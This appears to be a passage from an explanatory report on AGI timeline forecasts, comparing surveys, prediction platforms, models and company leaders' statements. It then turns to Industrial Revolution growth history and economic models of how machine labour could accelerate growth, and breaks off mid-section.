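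Genewein supports the case for the other routes by extrapolating costs. If hardware and software keep improving, a mental task that takes $1 billion of compute today might cost $1,000 in ten years, a millionfold fall, or about fourfold a year. According to *Что будет после AGI*, even a cautious estimate in the essay allows for more than 1,000 times as many agents by 2030. Genewein thinks that greater speed and numbers might be enough for some forms of superintelligence once AGI exists, but not if the agents lack an ability that the task requires. For example, if a system can't judge which experiments are worth running, making a thousand copies of it would mostly just increase the number of experiments.

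## Forecasts, what they define as AGI, and their record

The latest forecasts for AGI run from 2027 to 2098, and few of them describe the same event. Kanchwala reports Demis Hassabis's forecast, and Inc. Russia reports Shane Legg's. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a small group that models AI progress. The two dates from Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, come from its July 2026 question list. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, published its panel's answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) covers the newest survey by the research project AI Impacts.

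| Forecaster | Stated | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | "Superhuman AI researcher": a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | None stated separately |
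| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI: the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 65% by 2028 | None reported |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years, so about 2028 or 2029 | None reported |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes four tests | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system": harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 | None |
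| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 | Science continues without major disruption |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
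| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines can fully take over every occupation | 50% by 2098 | Science continues without major disruption |

Reports of Legg's forecast differ slightly on the deadline. In September, 凤凰网 reported his forecast as 50% "by 2028", while Inc. Russia's wording for his new 65% forecast is closer to "before 2028". With so little time left, the difference could determine whether he is right.

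### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts surveys people by email who have recently published at leading AI conferences and journals. For the December 2024 round, it sent 19,874 invitations, got replies from about 10% and kept 1,580 of those replies. Each person pairs probabilities with the years by which an event might happen. The analysts fit a curve to each person's answers, average the curves and report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

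Some respondents estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Other respondents estimate when every occupation will be fully automatable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reported the best-known results, from the 2023 round.

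| Round | Respondents | Every task, 50% | Every occupation, 50% | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in every round it was at least 56 years later. Different people answer the two questions, so no single respondent has to be inconsistent. But both groups come from the same pool of researchers, so the wording must affect the answers.

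AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. People who hear "every task" may think of something like a benchmark, while people who hear "every occupation" may think of a nurse or a priest. The wording made less difference to the 10% dates, which in the 2023 round were 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

Both dates are earlier in the newer survey, by 5 years for tasks and 18 for occupations, but most of the gap between them remains. A journalist could truthfully report either 2042, the date for tasks, or 2098, the date for occupations, as the year by which researchers expect machines to overtake people. The answers are nearly two years old, so they don't reflect any model released since.

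Small changes to a definition can matter almost as much. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three conferences when AI could automate a given share of the tasks people are paid to do. Raising the share from 90% to 99% doubled the median answer from 25 years to 50.

The choice of respondents also affects the results. In the same survey, people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than people at the two general conferences. This matters for a much-quoted poll from 2012 and 2013, in which Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, found a median of about 2040 to 2050. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the most cited AI researchers.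 AI Impacts may now have the opposite problem, because frontier companies publish less at the conferences it draws on, so their staff are probably under-represented.

Researchers also sometimes change their own answers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when some of the 2016 respondents were surveyed again in 2019, their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small to rule out chance.

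A newer poll, by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, gave much earlier dates. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% of the 103 researchers thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. In total, 66% thought AGI already existed or would within five years. Yet 52.4% thought it would need a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% held both views. A sample of 103 is limited evidence, and Cybernews also set a far lower standard than AI Impacts, which requires machines to do everything better and more cheaply than people.

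### Platforms and panels

Metaculus users assign probabilities to a range of dates and can revise them at any time. The site combines their entries, giving more weight to recent ones, and scores users once the answer is known. This works well for questions about next year, but users forecasting AGI get no feedback until it arrives.

The date also depends on the exact tests in the question. A "weakly general" system has to pass for human in a conversation with judges, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics part of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. Chatbots have been good at school mathematics for years, so the August 2028 date may depend as much on when someone will run all four tests on one system as on when a system could pass them. The "first general AI system"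 also has to assemble a model car from instructions, which probably explains part of the extra four years.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, the public and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on geopolitical questions. According to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr, the institute wants specific numerical predictions so that it can measure their accuracy later. The institute's AGI question is harder to score than most because it depends on whether a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

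The panel's median date of 2050 is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The panel's median estimate of that chance was 80%. Someone who held both median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and would not reach 50% until some years later.

### Explicit models

The AI Futures Project runs many simulations of AI progress with different assumptions and counts how many reach a milestone by each date. Its main milestone used to be the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. The project used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need.

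A model like this makes its assumptions visible, but forecasters still have to choose them. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he lowered the time horizon he thought the coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

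They now prefer to project how much AI speeds up programmers. They assume that the speed-up minus one doubles at regular intervals. If AI now makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the extra 0.5 becomes 1 and then 2, so programmers become twice and then three times as fast as they would be without AI.

The November forecast for a superhuman AI researcher relies mainly on METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Most of their simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the simulations from their existing model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, the median forecast was February 2027.

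Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large. Keeping only the fast simulations makes sense if the real world is an unusually fast case, but if the model is wrong about how AI speeds up research, the remaining simulations may also be wrong about 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and reached no strong conclusions. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. Several of the extrapolations also draw on data about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

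Thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's own median for this milestone moved from about 2030 to 2027. A three-year shift after one report suggests that such medians are uncertain by at least that much. Thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can produce very different dates.

### Statements by company leaders

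Company leaders know about unreleased models and research plans that other forecasters can't see, but their forecasts often lack the details needed to check them. Business Standard (2026) reports that on 1 December, Sam Altman predicted that people's expectations of AI would be completely different a year later, at the close of 2027. He didn't name an event, so almost any outcome would fit. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the institute's launch essay as saying of AI's remaining weaknesses that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon". The essay gives no date.

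Hassabis names both an event and a range of dates. Earlier in 2026 he said three to five years, so he has since brought the date forward, although outlets disagree about his earlier figures. He gives no probability for the range, so it is unclear how wrong he would be if AGI arrived in 2031. In January 2025 Dario Amodei expected AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, so his forecast comes due between January 2027 and January 2028.

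### Legg's 2028 and the panel's 2050

Legg's forecast and the panel's are for different systems, and their dates are more than 20 years apart. Legg's minimal AGI has to do what most people can typically do, while the panel's AGI has to beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, including tax lawyers, architects and translators. A system could meet Legg's standard and still write worse contracts than nearly any lawyer. Someone could therefore consistently expect minimal AGI in 2028 and the panel's version much later.

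Different definitions don't explain the whole gap between the forecasts. Hassabis's standard is arguably higher than the panel's, since it includes the abilities of the greatest scientists, yet he expects AI to meet it by about 2029. The AI Futures Project forecasts a system that can automate all white-collar work, which resembles the panel's AGI. The project gives this system a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while someone with the panel's median views would give AGI about a 40% chance by 2050, more than two decades later.

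Part of that gap may be due to timing. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report, and until that report the AI Futures Project had later dates too. The condition also matters, because a deliberate slowdown could make the project's dates irrelevant without proving its model wrong. Amodei has called for such a slowdown, and Legg thinks the idea is "worth considering".

The rest of the disagreement is mainly about whether progress on tasks with checkable answers will spread to work that requires judgement. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the safety researcher Paul Christiano says he expects AI to soon automate AI research, as it has already automated mathematics, and much faster progress to follow within a year or two. The models' poor results on METR's judgement tasks are evidence against this. Newsroom America reports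 that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that such weakness on open-ended work didn't surprise him. Naam also doubts the forecasts of imminent superintelligence because of data from real work inside AI companies.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes recursive self-improvement seriously but argues that nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. This argument is compatible with Legg's event happening early, because that event concerns only what a system can do.

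### Predictions that failed

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be "substantially solved" within a generation. Neither prediction came close. Programs of the time could prove theorems in logic and play decent checkers, and both men took this as a sign that other abilities would follow. People who expect AGI soon because AI is good at mathematics and programming could be making the same mistake, but they have far more evidence than Simon, including years of measured progress and systems that can attempt nearly any written task.

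Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in 2012. They found that experts' predictions closely resembled both non-experts' predictions and earlier predictions that had already failed. The most common forecast was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. Many of the predicted dates had not yet arrived, so BreezyScroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* overstates the finding when it says experts were no more accurate than the public.

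Some current forecasts fall in the same range. The AI Impacts date of 2042 was 18 years away when researchers gave it, and the panel's 2050 was 24 years away. But the AI Impacts surveys as a whole don't fit the old joke that AGI is always 20 years away. In 2016, the date when AI could do every task was 45 years away. If researchers had pushed it back a year every year, it would still have been 45 years away in 2024.

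### Predictions that progress overtook

Recent forecasters have more often been too cautious, at least about test scores. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems. The forecasters expected the best system to score about 13% by mid-2022, and it scored 50%. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares later forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

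| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, difficult programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
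| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

*AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project that many readers found extreme. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

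Researchers did especially badly on mathematics. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, they expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. A year later the median had moved to about 2054. Less than two years after that, Levent Alpöge and Claude produced their proof of the Riemann hypothesis. One could argue that AI alone hasn't solved such a problem yet, because Alpöge chose the approach, but that hardly explains an error of nearly three decades. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

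The speed-up at Anthropic also surprised specialists. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, thezvi notes, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the opposite impression. Only one of the five well-known predictions it had settled by September came true. That prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be extreme, and five are too few to estimate a success rate.

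The two records also measure different things. Todd's comparison mostly covers benchmark scores and revenue, while several of the failed predictions were about AI's effect on jobs. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right. The recent record is therefore a reason to expect AI to pass tests sooner than the panel's members think, but a much weaker reason to expect it to replace professionals sooner.

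### Incentives

Leaders of AI companies benefit when investors believe that AGI is near. Anthropic has just sold shares to the public, and OpenAI needs enormous sums for computing. Other forecasters also have something at stake. The AI Futures Project wants governments and companies to slow down, and an early date makes that more urgent. Critics who have doubted AI for years would lose credibility if AGI arrived soon. Some writers on both sides sell newsletters, which do better with striking claims than with cautious ones.

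A forecaster's motives are a reason to ask for evidence, but they don't show which way the forecast is wrong. Someone judging by motives alone would have trusted the superforecasters over the company leaders, but the leaders did better in Todd's comparison.

Forecasters' motives are also hard to separate from their knowledge. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Anthropic, found that 91% of the company's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Staff may own shares, and people who believe in AGI are more likely to join such a company. But staff also work with better models than the public does, and their work involves a lot of programming, which AI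 is best at.

In a blog post at the end of 2011, more than two years before Google bought DeepMind, Legg gave 2028 as his average date for human-level AGI. His forecast is easier to judge than one made during the investment boom of the 2020s, because the boom can't explain why he chose that year. But he has defended the date for so long that he may be slow to give it up.

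## What the Industrial Revolution changed, and how fast

People who expect AGI to transform society often compare it with the Industrial Revolution, the shift to machines, factories and coal that began in Britain around 1760. In a 2025 interview with *The Guardian*, Demis Hassabis said the change from AGI could be ten times as big and perhaps ten times as fast. Understanding that claim requires knowing how big and how fast the Industrial Revolution was, and its first decades were slower than its name suggests.

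### Seven centuries of British growth

Economic historians have rebuilt Britain's national accounts from old records. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimated the output of farming, industry and services for each year from 1270 to 1870. For farming, they worked out harvests and herds from manor accounts, inventories of dead farmers' estates and later farm accounts. Some parts rest on assumptions, such as housing growing in line with population. The table uses growth rates from Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, and converts them into doubling times:

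years to double = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth rate)

| Period | Output, growth per year | Population, growth per year | Output per person, growth per year | Years for output to double | Years for output per person to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1270s–1700 | 0.22% | 0.04% | 0.18% | 315 | 385 |
| 1700–1750s | 0.49% | 0.30% | 0.19% | 142 | 365 |
| 1750s–1800s | 1.21% | 0.77% | 0.44% | 58 | 158 |
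| 1800s–1850s | 2.08% | 1.34% | 0.74% | 34 | 94 |
| 1870–1913 | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 37 | 87 |
| 1950–1973 | 2.9% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 24 | 29 |

The first row covers England, the next three Great Britain and the last two the United Kingdom.

Growth began more slowly than the half-century averages suggest. *Industrialization* (Crafts, 2014) puts growth in output per person at 0.4% a year from 1760 to 1800, 0.3% from 1800 to 1830 and 0.9% from 1830 to 1860. Output per person rose by about 28% over the 70 years to 1830. At 2% a year, the same rise would take under 13 years.

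Older histories described a much sharper take-off. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that output per worker grew by 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley published much lower figures in 1992, and newer accounts support them. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) calculates that output per worker rose by 39.0% between 1780 and 1840 on the older Crafts–Harley method and by 38.4% on Broadberry and colleagues' figures. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because Broadberry and colleagues based their index of industry after 1700 on Crafts and Harley's.

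Output per person in England had even grown faster in earlier periods. Broadberry gives 0.76% a year for the half-century after the Black Death and 0.82% for the second half of the seventeenth century. But population was falling in both periods, so each person had more land and equipment to work with. That kind of growth can't last, and after 1400 output per person stayed roughly flat for about 250 years.

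In the nineteenth century, output per person kept rising while the population grew quickly. Crafts cites estimates that the earlier economy could absorb population growth of just under 0.5% a year before living standards fell. Between 1770 and 1820, the population grew by 1.13% a year. In the earlier economy, growth that fast would have cut real wages by about a quarter, but they rose slightly. Output per person also shrank less often and less severely in Britain, and Broadberry considers this more important to Britain's rise than fast growth.

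Growth also spread to other countries, though very unevenly. Britain's share of world industrial production rose from 1.9% in 1750 to 22.9% in 1880, but by 1913 the United States had overtaken it with 32.0%. China's share fell from 32.8% in 1750 to 3.6% in 1913. In the countries that industrialised, modest annual growth compounded over time. At 2% a year, output per person is seven times as high after a century.

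### How long steam took

Steam power contributed little to this early growth, although it is the usual example of a general-purpose technology. Thomas Newcomen built an engine to pump water out of mines in 1712, and James Watt patented a much more efficient one in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reports that Britain had only 35,000 horsepower of steam in 1800, compared with 120,000 of water power. Steam matched water only in 1830, at 160,000 horsepower, when steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. By 1870, steam supplied more than 2 million horsepower.

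Crafts measures what steam added to growth with a method called growth accounting. For engines in mines and factories, the main formula is:

contribution = engines' share of national income × growth in steam power per worker + savings from cheaper steam power

Between 1800 and 1830, steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year. But income from steam engines was only 0.4% of national income, so this growth added just 0.004 × 3.9, or about 0.02 percentage points a year, to growth in output per worker. Between 1870 and 1910, steam power per worker grew at the same rate, but it added more than five times as much because the engines' share of national income had risen to 2.2%. A technology can spread quickly for decades without much effect on the whole economy if it starts from a small enough base.

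Crafts estimates that steam, including railways, added 0.01 percentage points to yearly growth in output per worker before 1800 and 0.02 in 1800–1830. Its contribution rose to 0.20 points in 1830–1850, mostly because of railways, and peaked at 0.41 in 1850–1870. The peak came 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent.

Part of the delay was technical. Watt's engines used low pressure and burned a lot of coal. In a typical Lancashire cotton mill, a horsepower of steam cost £20.40 a year in 1800 and the same in 1830. Engineers could save much more coal with high pressure, but this required stronger boilers, and physicists did not explain why it worked until around 1850. By 1870 the annual cost of a horsepower had fallen to £8.

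The industries that used steam were also small. Textiles, metals and machine-making together employed 13.4% of workers even in 1851, and almost half of all steam power in 1870 was in mining and cotton. Farms, shops and households used little steam power.

Growth accounting leaves out side benefits, such as steam letting factories cluster in cities. Crafts thinks these benefits were negligible before 1850, because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. He thinks they were probably larger afterwards, so including them would make steam's effect look even later. The method also doesn't show how fast Britain would have grown without steam, because investors would have put their money into something else.

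Kishtainy (2025) uses Crafts's finding in *A New Industrial Revolution?* to argue that AI's full effect will also take time, though it may come sooner than steam's did.

### Health, poverty, energy and war

Output per person leaves out much of what people mean when they call the Industrial Revolution the largest change in recorded history. Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* therefore compares several measures from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE.

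Average life expectancy at birth worldwide probably stayed between 25 and 30 years until about 1800. It then rose by about 36 years, more than seven times the width of that range. Nearly everyone lived in extreme poverty for nearly all of history, but by 2000 most people didn't. The historian Ian Morris estimates that the energy each person used, in food, fuel and materials, rose very slowly until just after 1800 and then rose sharply. His scores for war-making capacity change so much that the difference between a Roman army and an eighteenth-century one is invisible on the same chart. Muehlhauser includes war because a society that can bomb the other side of the world within hours can also send goods there.

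World output per person followed the same path, staying between $90 and $200 until 1800 and reaching $6,539 in 2000, according to Muehlhauser's figures in 1990 dollars. The early figures are too low to take literally, because economic historians often put bare subsistence at about $400 in the same units. The rise was very large under any plausible estimate, but any precise multiple, such as 33-fold, depends on how researchers value goods that didn't exist in 1800.

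On most of these measures, the curve bends between about 1800 and 1880. This fits the British accounts, in which the large gains also come late. The timing doesn't prove that industry caused all of the gains. Muehlhauser assumes that it did but thinks the assumption could well be wrong. Vaccines and clean water, for example, account for much of the increase in life expectancy. He also found no long-run data on happiness or social life.

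### Has growth always been speeding up?

The comparison with AGI often relies on a much longer history, because another acceleration would be less surprising if growth has sped up several times before.

In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) models two million years of world output as three periods of steady exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. Output multiplied by a few hundred in each period, and grew about 100 times as fast in each as in the one before. In his rounded figures, output doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, 1,000 years under farming and 15 years under industry. Another hundredfold speed-up would cut the doubling time to about 55 days.

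Hanson says the pattern only "weakly suggests" such a future. His early post in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) gave a range from one month to four years. Three modes provide only two transitions to generalise from, and neither shows what would cause a third.

Michael Kremer's model does provide a cause. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that many people can use an idea at once without using it up, so a larger population produces more ideas for everyone. In simplified form, the model has three equations:

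1. Y = A × Pᵃ
2. Y ÷ P = a constant
3. growth rate of A = g × P

Y is output, A is technology, P is population and g is the number of useful ideas each person contributes. The exponent a is below 1 because land is fixed, so doubling the number of farmers less than doubles the harvest. The second equation comes from Thomas Malthus. Whenever people have more than they need to live on, they raise more surviving children, until income per person falls back to that level. The third equation links ideas to population.

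The first two equations imply that population grows 1 ÷ (1 − a) times as fast as technology. If a is 0.5, technology that is 1% better supports 2% more people. Adding the third gives:

growth rate of P = [g ÷ (1 − a)] × P

The growth rate is therefore proportional to the population. If 100 million people take 1,000 years to become 200 million, the next doubling takes 500 years and the one after that 250. The doubling times add up to 2,000 years, at which point the formula gives an infinite population.

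World population roughly followed this pattern until the mid-twentieth century. It was about 170 million in the year 1 and grew by about 0.04% a year over the next thousand years. In 1500 it was about 425 million, and it grew by 0.2% a year until 1750. Kremer also compares societies that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. The regions that started with more people, the most populous being Europe, Asia and Africa combined, later had better technology and faster population growth. This supports the model, but the comparison covers only a few regions, which also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

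The pattern stopped when birth rates fell. As people in industrial countries became richer, they had fewer children, so better technology raised incomes instead of population and the second equation no longer held. World population grew by about 1.8% a year in the second half of the twentieth century, starting from 2.5 billion. If population growth had stayed proportional to population size, it would now be above 5% a year, but it is below 1%. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Besiroglu, Clancy points out that electricity, chemicals and computers transformed daily life while American growth stayed close to 2%. Besiroglu answers that none of these could fully replace human workers, so growth still depended on population, which for biological reasons can't grow faster than mid-single-digit percentages a year. He thinks AI could restart the loop, because companies can build new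 AI workers much faster than families can raise children.

In 2020 David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a more flexible version of the idea to estimates of world output over the past 12,000 years. Roughly, the growth rate in his model depends on output raised to a power B, plus random shocks. Growth is exponential if B is zero, but if B is above zero, growth keeps accelerating and output becomes infinite at a finite date. Roodman's best fit had B above zero and a median date of 2047. He didn't expect infinite output, and took the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than a century of steady growth suggests. Recent data fit the curve badly, since growth in world output has slowed from about 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% more recently.

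In the same year, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, objected that the ancient data are too poor to support such a curve. For prehistory, scholars often estimate population by multiplying the area people occupied by the population density of modern hunter-gatherers. Estimates made this way grow slowly as people move onto new continents, even if their technology never improved. Estimates for later periods are also rough, and they don't show smooth acceleration. In the data behind Kremer's pattern, population grew about 0.12% a year in the last thousand years BCE, but only 0.04% a year in the next thousand.

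Because the ancient numbers are unreliable, the same data can fit two very different histories. In one, growth sped up gradually for ten thousand years, and the Industrial Revolution was the steep end of the curve. In the other, growth was slow throughout the farming era and then jumped once, between about 1700 and 1900. Roodman's curve fits well partly because it connects a slow past with a fast present, which a single jump would also do.

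Research on productivity gives some support to the idea that growth changed in jumps. Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2023) finds that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage, and that this amount stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. An increase of 2 is 2% growth from 100 but only 1% from 200, so percentage growth slows between steps. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reaches the same conclusion and finds that professional forecasts fit it too. Both papers cover productivity in recent centuries, so their findings can't settle what happened in ancient times.

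Which of the two histories is right affects how much we can infer about AGI from the past. If growth accelerated for millennia because more minds produced more ideas, a sudden increase in artificial minds should speed it up again. If growth jumped only once, that shows it can change greatly, but the case for another jump has to rest on what AGI could do.

### What "ten times" would mean

Hassabis's phrase could refer to several different futures. Crafts's growth rates imply that output per person in Britain rose by about 68% between 1760 and 1860, an average of 0.5% a year. The table shows different ways of multiplying that change by ten.

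| Meaning | Output per person multiplied by | Time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1760–1860 | 1.7 | 100 years | 0.5% |
| The same change, ten times as fast | 1.7 | 10 years | 5.3% |
| Ten times the percentage gain, in a tenth of the time | 7.8 | 10 years | 23% |
| Ten such revolutions in a row, all in a tenth of the time | 178 | 10 years | 68% |
| Ten such revolutions in a row, each taking ten years | 178 | 100 years | 5.3% |

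Speeding up the Industrial Revolution tenfold would by itself mean growth of only 5.3% a year, because the original growth was so slow. That is less than three times the American average of the past century, and several East Asian countries have exceeded it for long periods while catching up with richer ones. But no country already at the technological frontier has sustained that rate for decades.

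The 23% version falls within the range that economists call explosive growth. Clancy and Besiroglu calculate that ten years of 20% annual growth would bring about as much progress as 90 years at today's pace. That is as much progress as separated covered wagons from rockets. At 68% a year, output per person would double in about 16 months.

Britain's total output grew more than its output per person because its population roughly tripled over the same century. Total output rose more than fivefold, and repeating that in ten years would require growth of 18% a year. Total output may be the better comparison for AGI if AI workers count as an addition to the workforce. The required growth rate also depends on the place and period chosen. Muehlhauser's 33-fold rise in world output per person took 200 years, and repeating it in 20 would require growth of about 19% a year.

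Multiplying the change by ten doesn't make sense for other measures. Ten times the gain in life expectancy would be 360 extra years. Extreme poverty can fall only to zero, so AGI couldn't repeat the reduction since 1800 even once.

"Ten times faster" might instead describe how soon a new technology has its main effect. Steam's contribution to growth peaked 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent, and a tenth of that is 8 to 10 years. If we count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, AI's contribution would peak between late 2030 and late 2032. If we count from the arrival of AGI, the peak would come 8 to 10 years after a date that forecasters still dispute.

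## How machine labour could raise economic growth

Economists who expect AGI to speed up growth usually argue that it would remove the main limit on output, as industrialisation did by making land less important.

### From land to labour

Before industrialization, nearly everything an economy produced depended on land. Fields grew the food, pasture fed the animals that did the heavy work, and woodland supplied the fuel. Because the amount of land was fixed, each extra farmer added less to the harvest than the one before, as in Kremer's model.

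Industry loosened this limit by replacing land with inputs that people could keep increasing. A coal mine takes up little ground but yields heat that would otherwise require large areas of woodland. Estimates published by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson in 2025 fit this account. Britain's population and capital grew quickly after 1750 while land rents stayed nearly flat in their data. Rents should have risen sharply if land had mattered as much as before. Steam engines can't have been the main reason at first, since Crafts found that they added almost nothing to growth before 1830. Imports of food and cotton, and coal burned for heat, probably mattered more.

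Labour is now the hardest input to increase. A company can order more machines, but the number of workers depends on how many children people had decades ago. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that about two-thirds of output goes to pay labour and that AI promises to be a substitute for it. With AGI, companies could add labour the way they now add machines.

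*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) surveys the models behind this argument. It starts from evidence that labour and capital are hard to substitute for each other today (their elasticity of substitution is at most 1), so the scarcer input holds output back. Capital grows along with output and labour doesn't, so rich countries have had to keep making each worker more productive, by about 2% a year. AI would change this if it made machines a close enough substitute for workers.

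Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, is cautious about how far machines have already replaced labour. If they were replacing it across the economy, labour's share of income should be falling and growth should be rising. He and Korinek find that growth isn't rising and that any increase in capital's share is modest and easy to explain in other ways. They also find little sign in the supply chains for robots and computers that machines are driving their own growth. One reason, given in *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation between Trammell, the economist Alex Imas and Patel, is that people still do much of the work further down the supply chain. For example, a robot may weld a car without help, but people designed the robot and mined the metal in it.

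The lack of change so far is only weak evidence about AGI, because current AI can't do most jobs. Trammell and Korinek also point out that if AI automates research first, economic statistics might give little warning. But labour may be harder to replace than farmland was, because people do many kinds of work.

### Adding machines to a fixed workforce

The standard formula for output shows why machines alone can't keep an economy growing today:

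Y = A × Kᵃ × L¹⁻ᵃ

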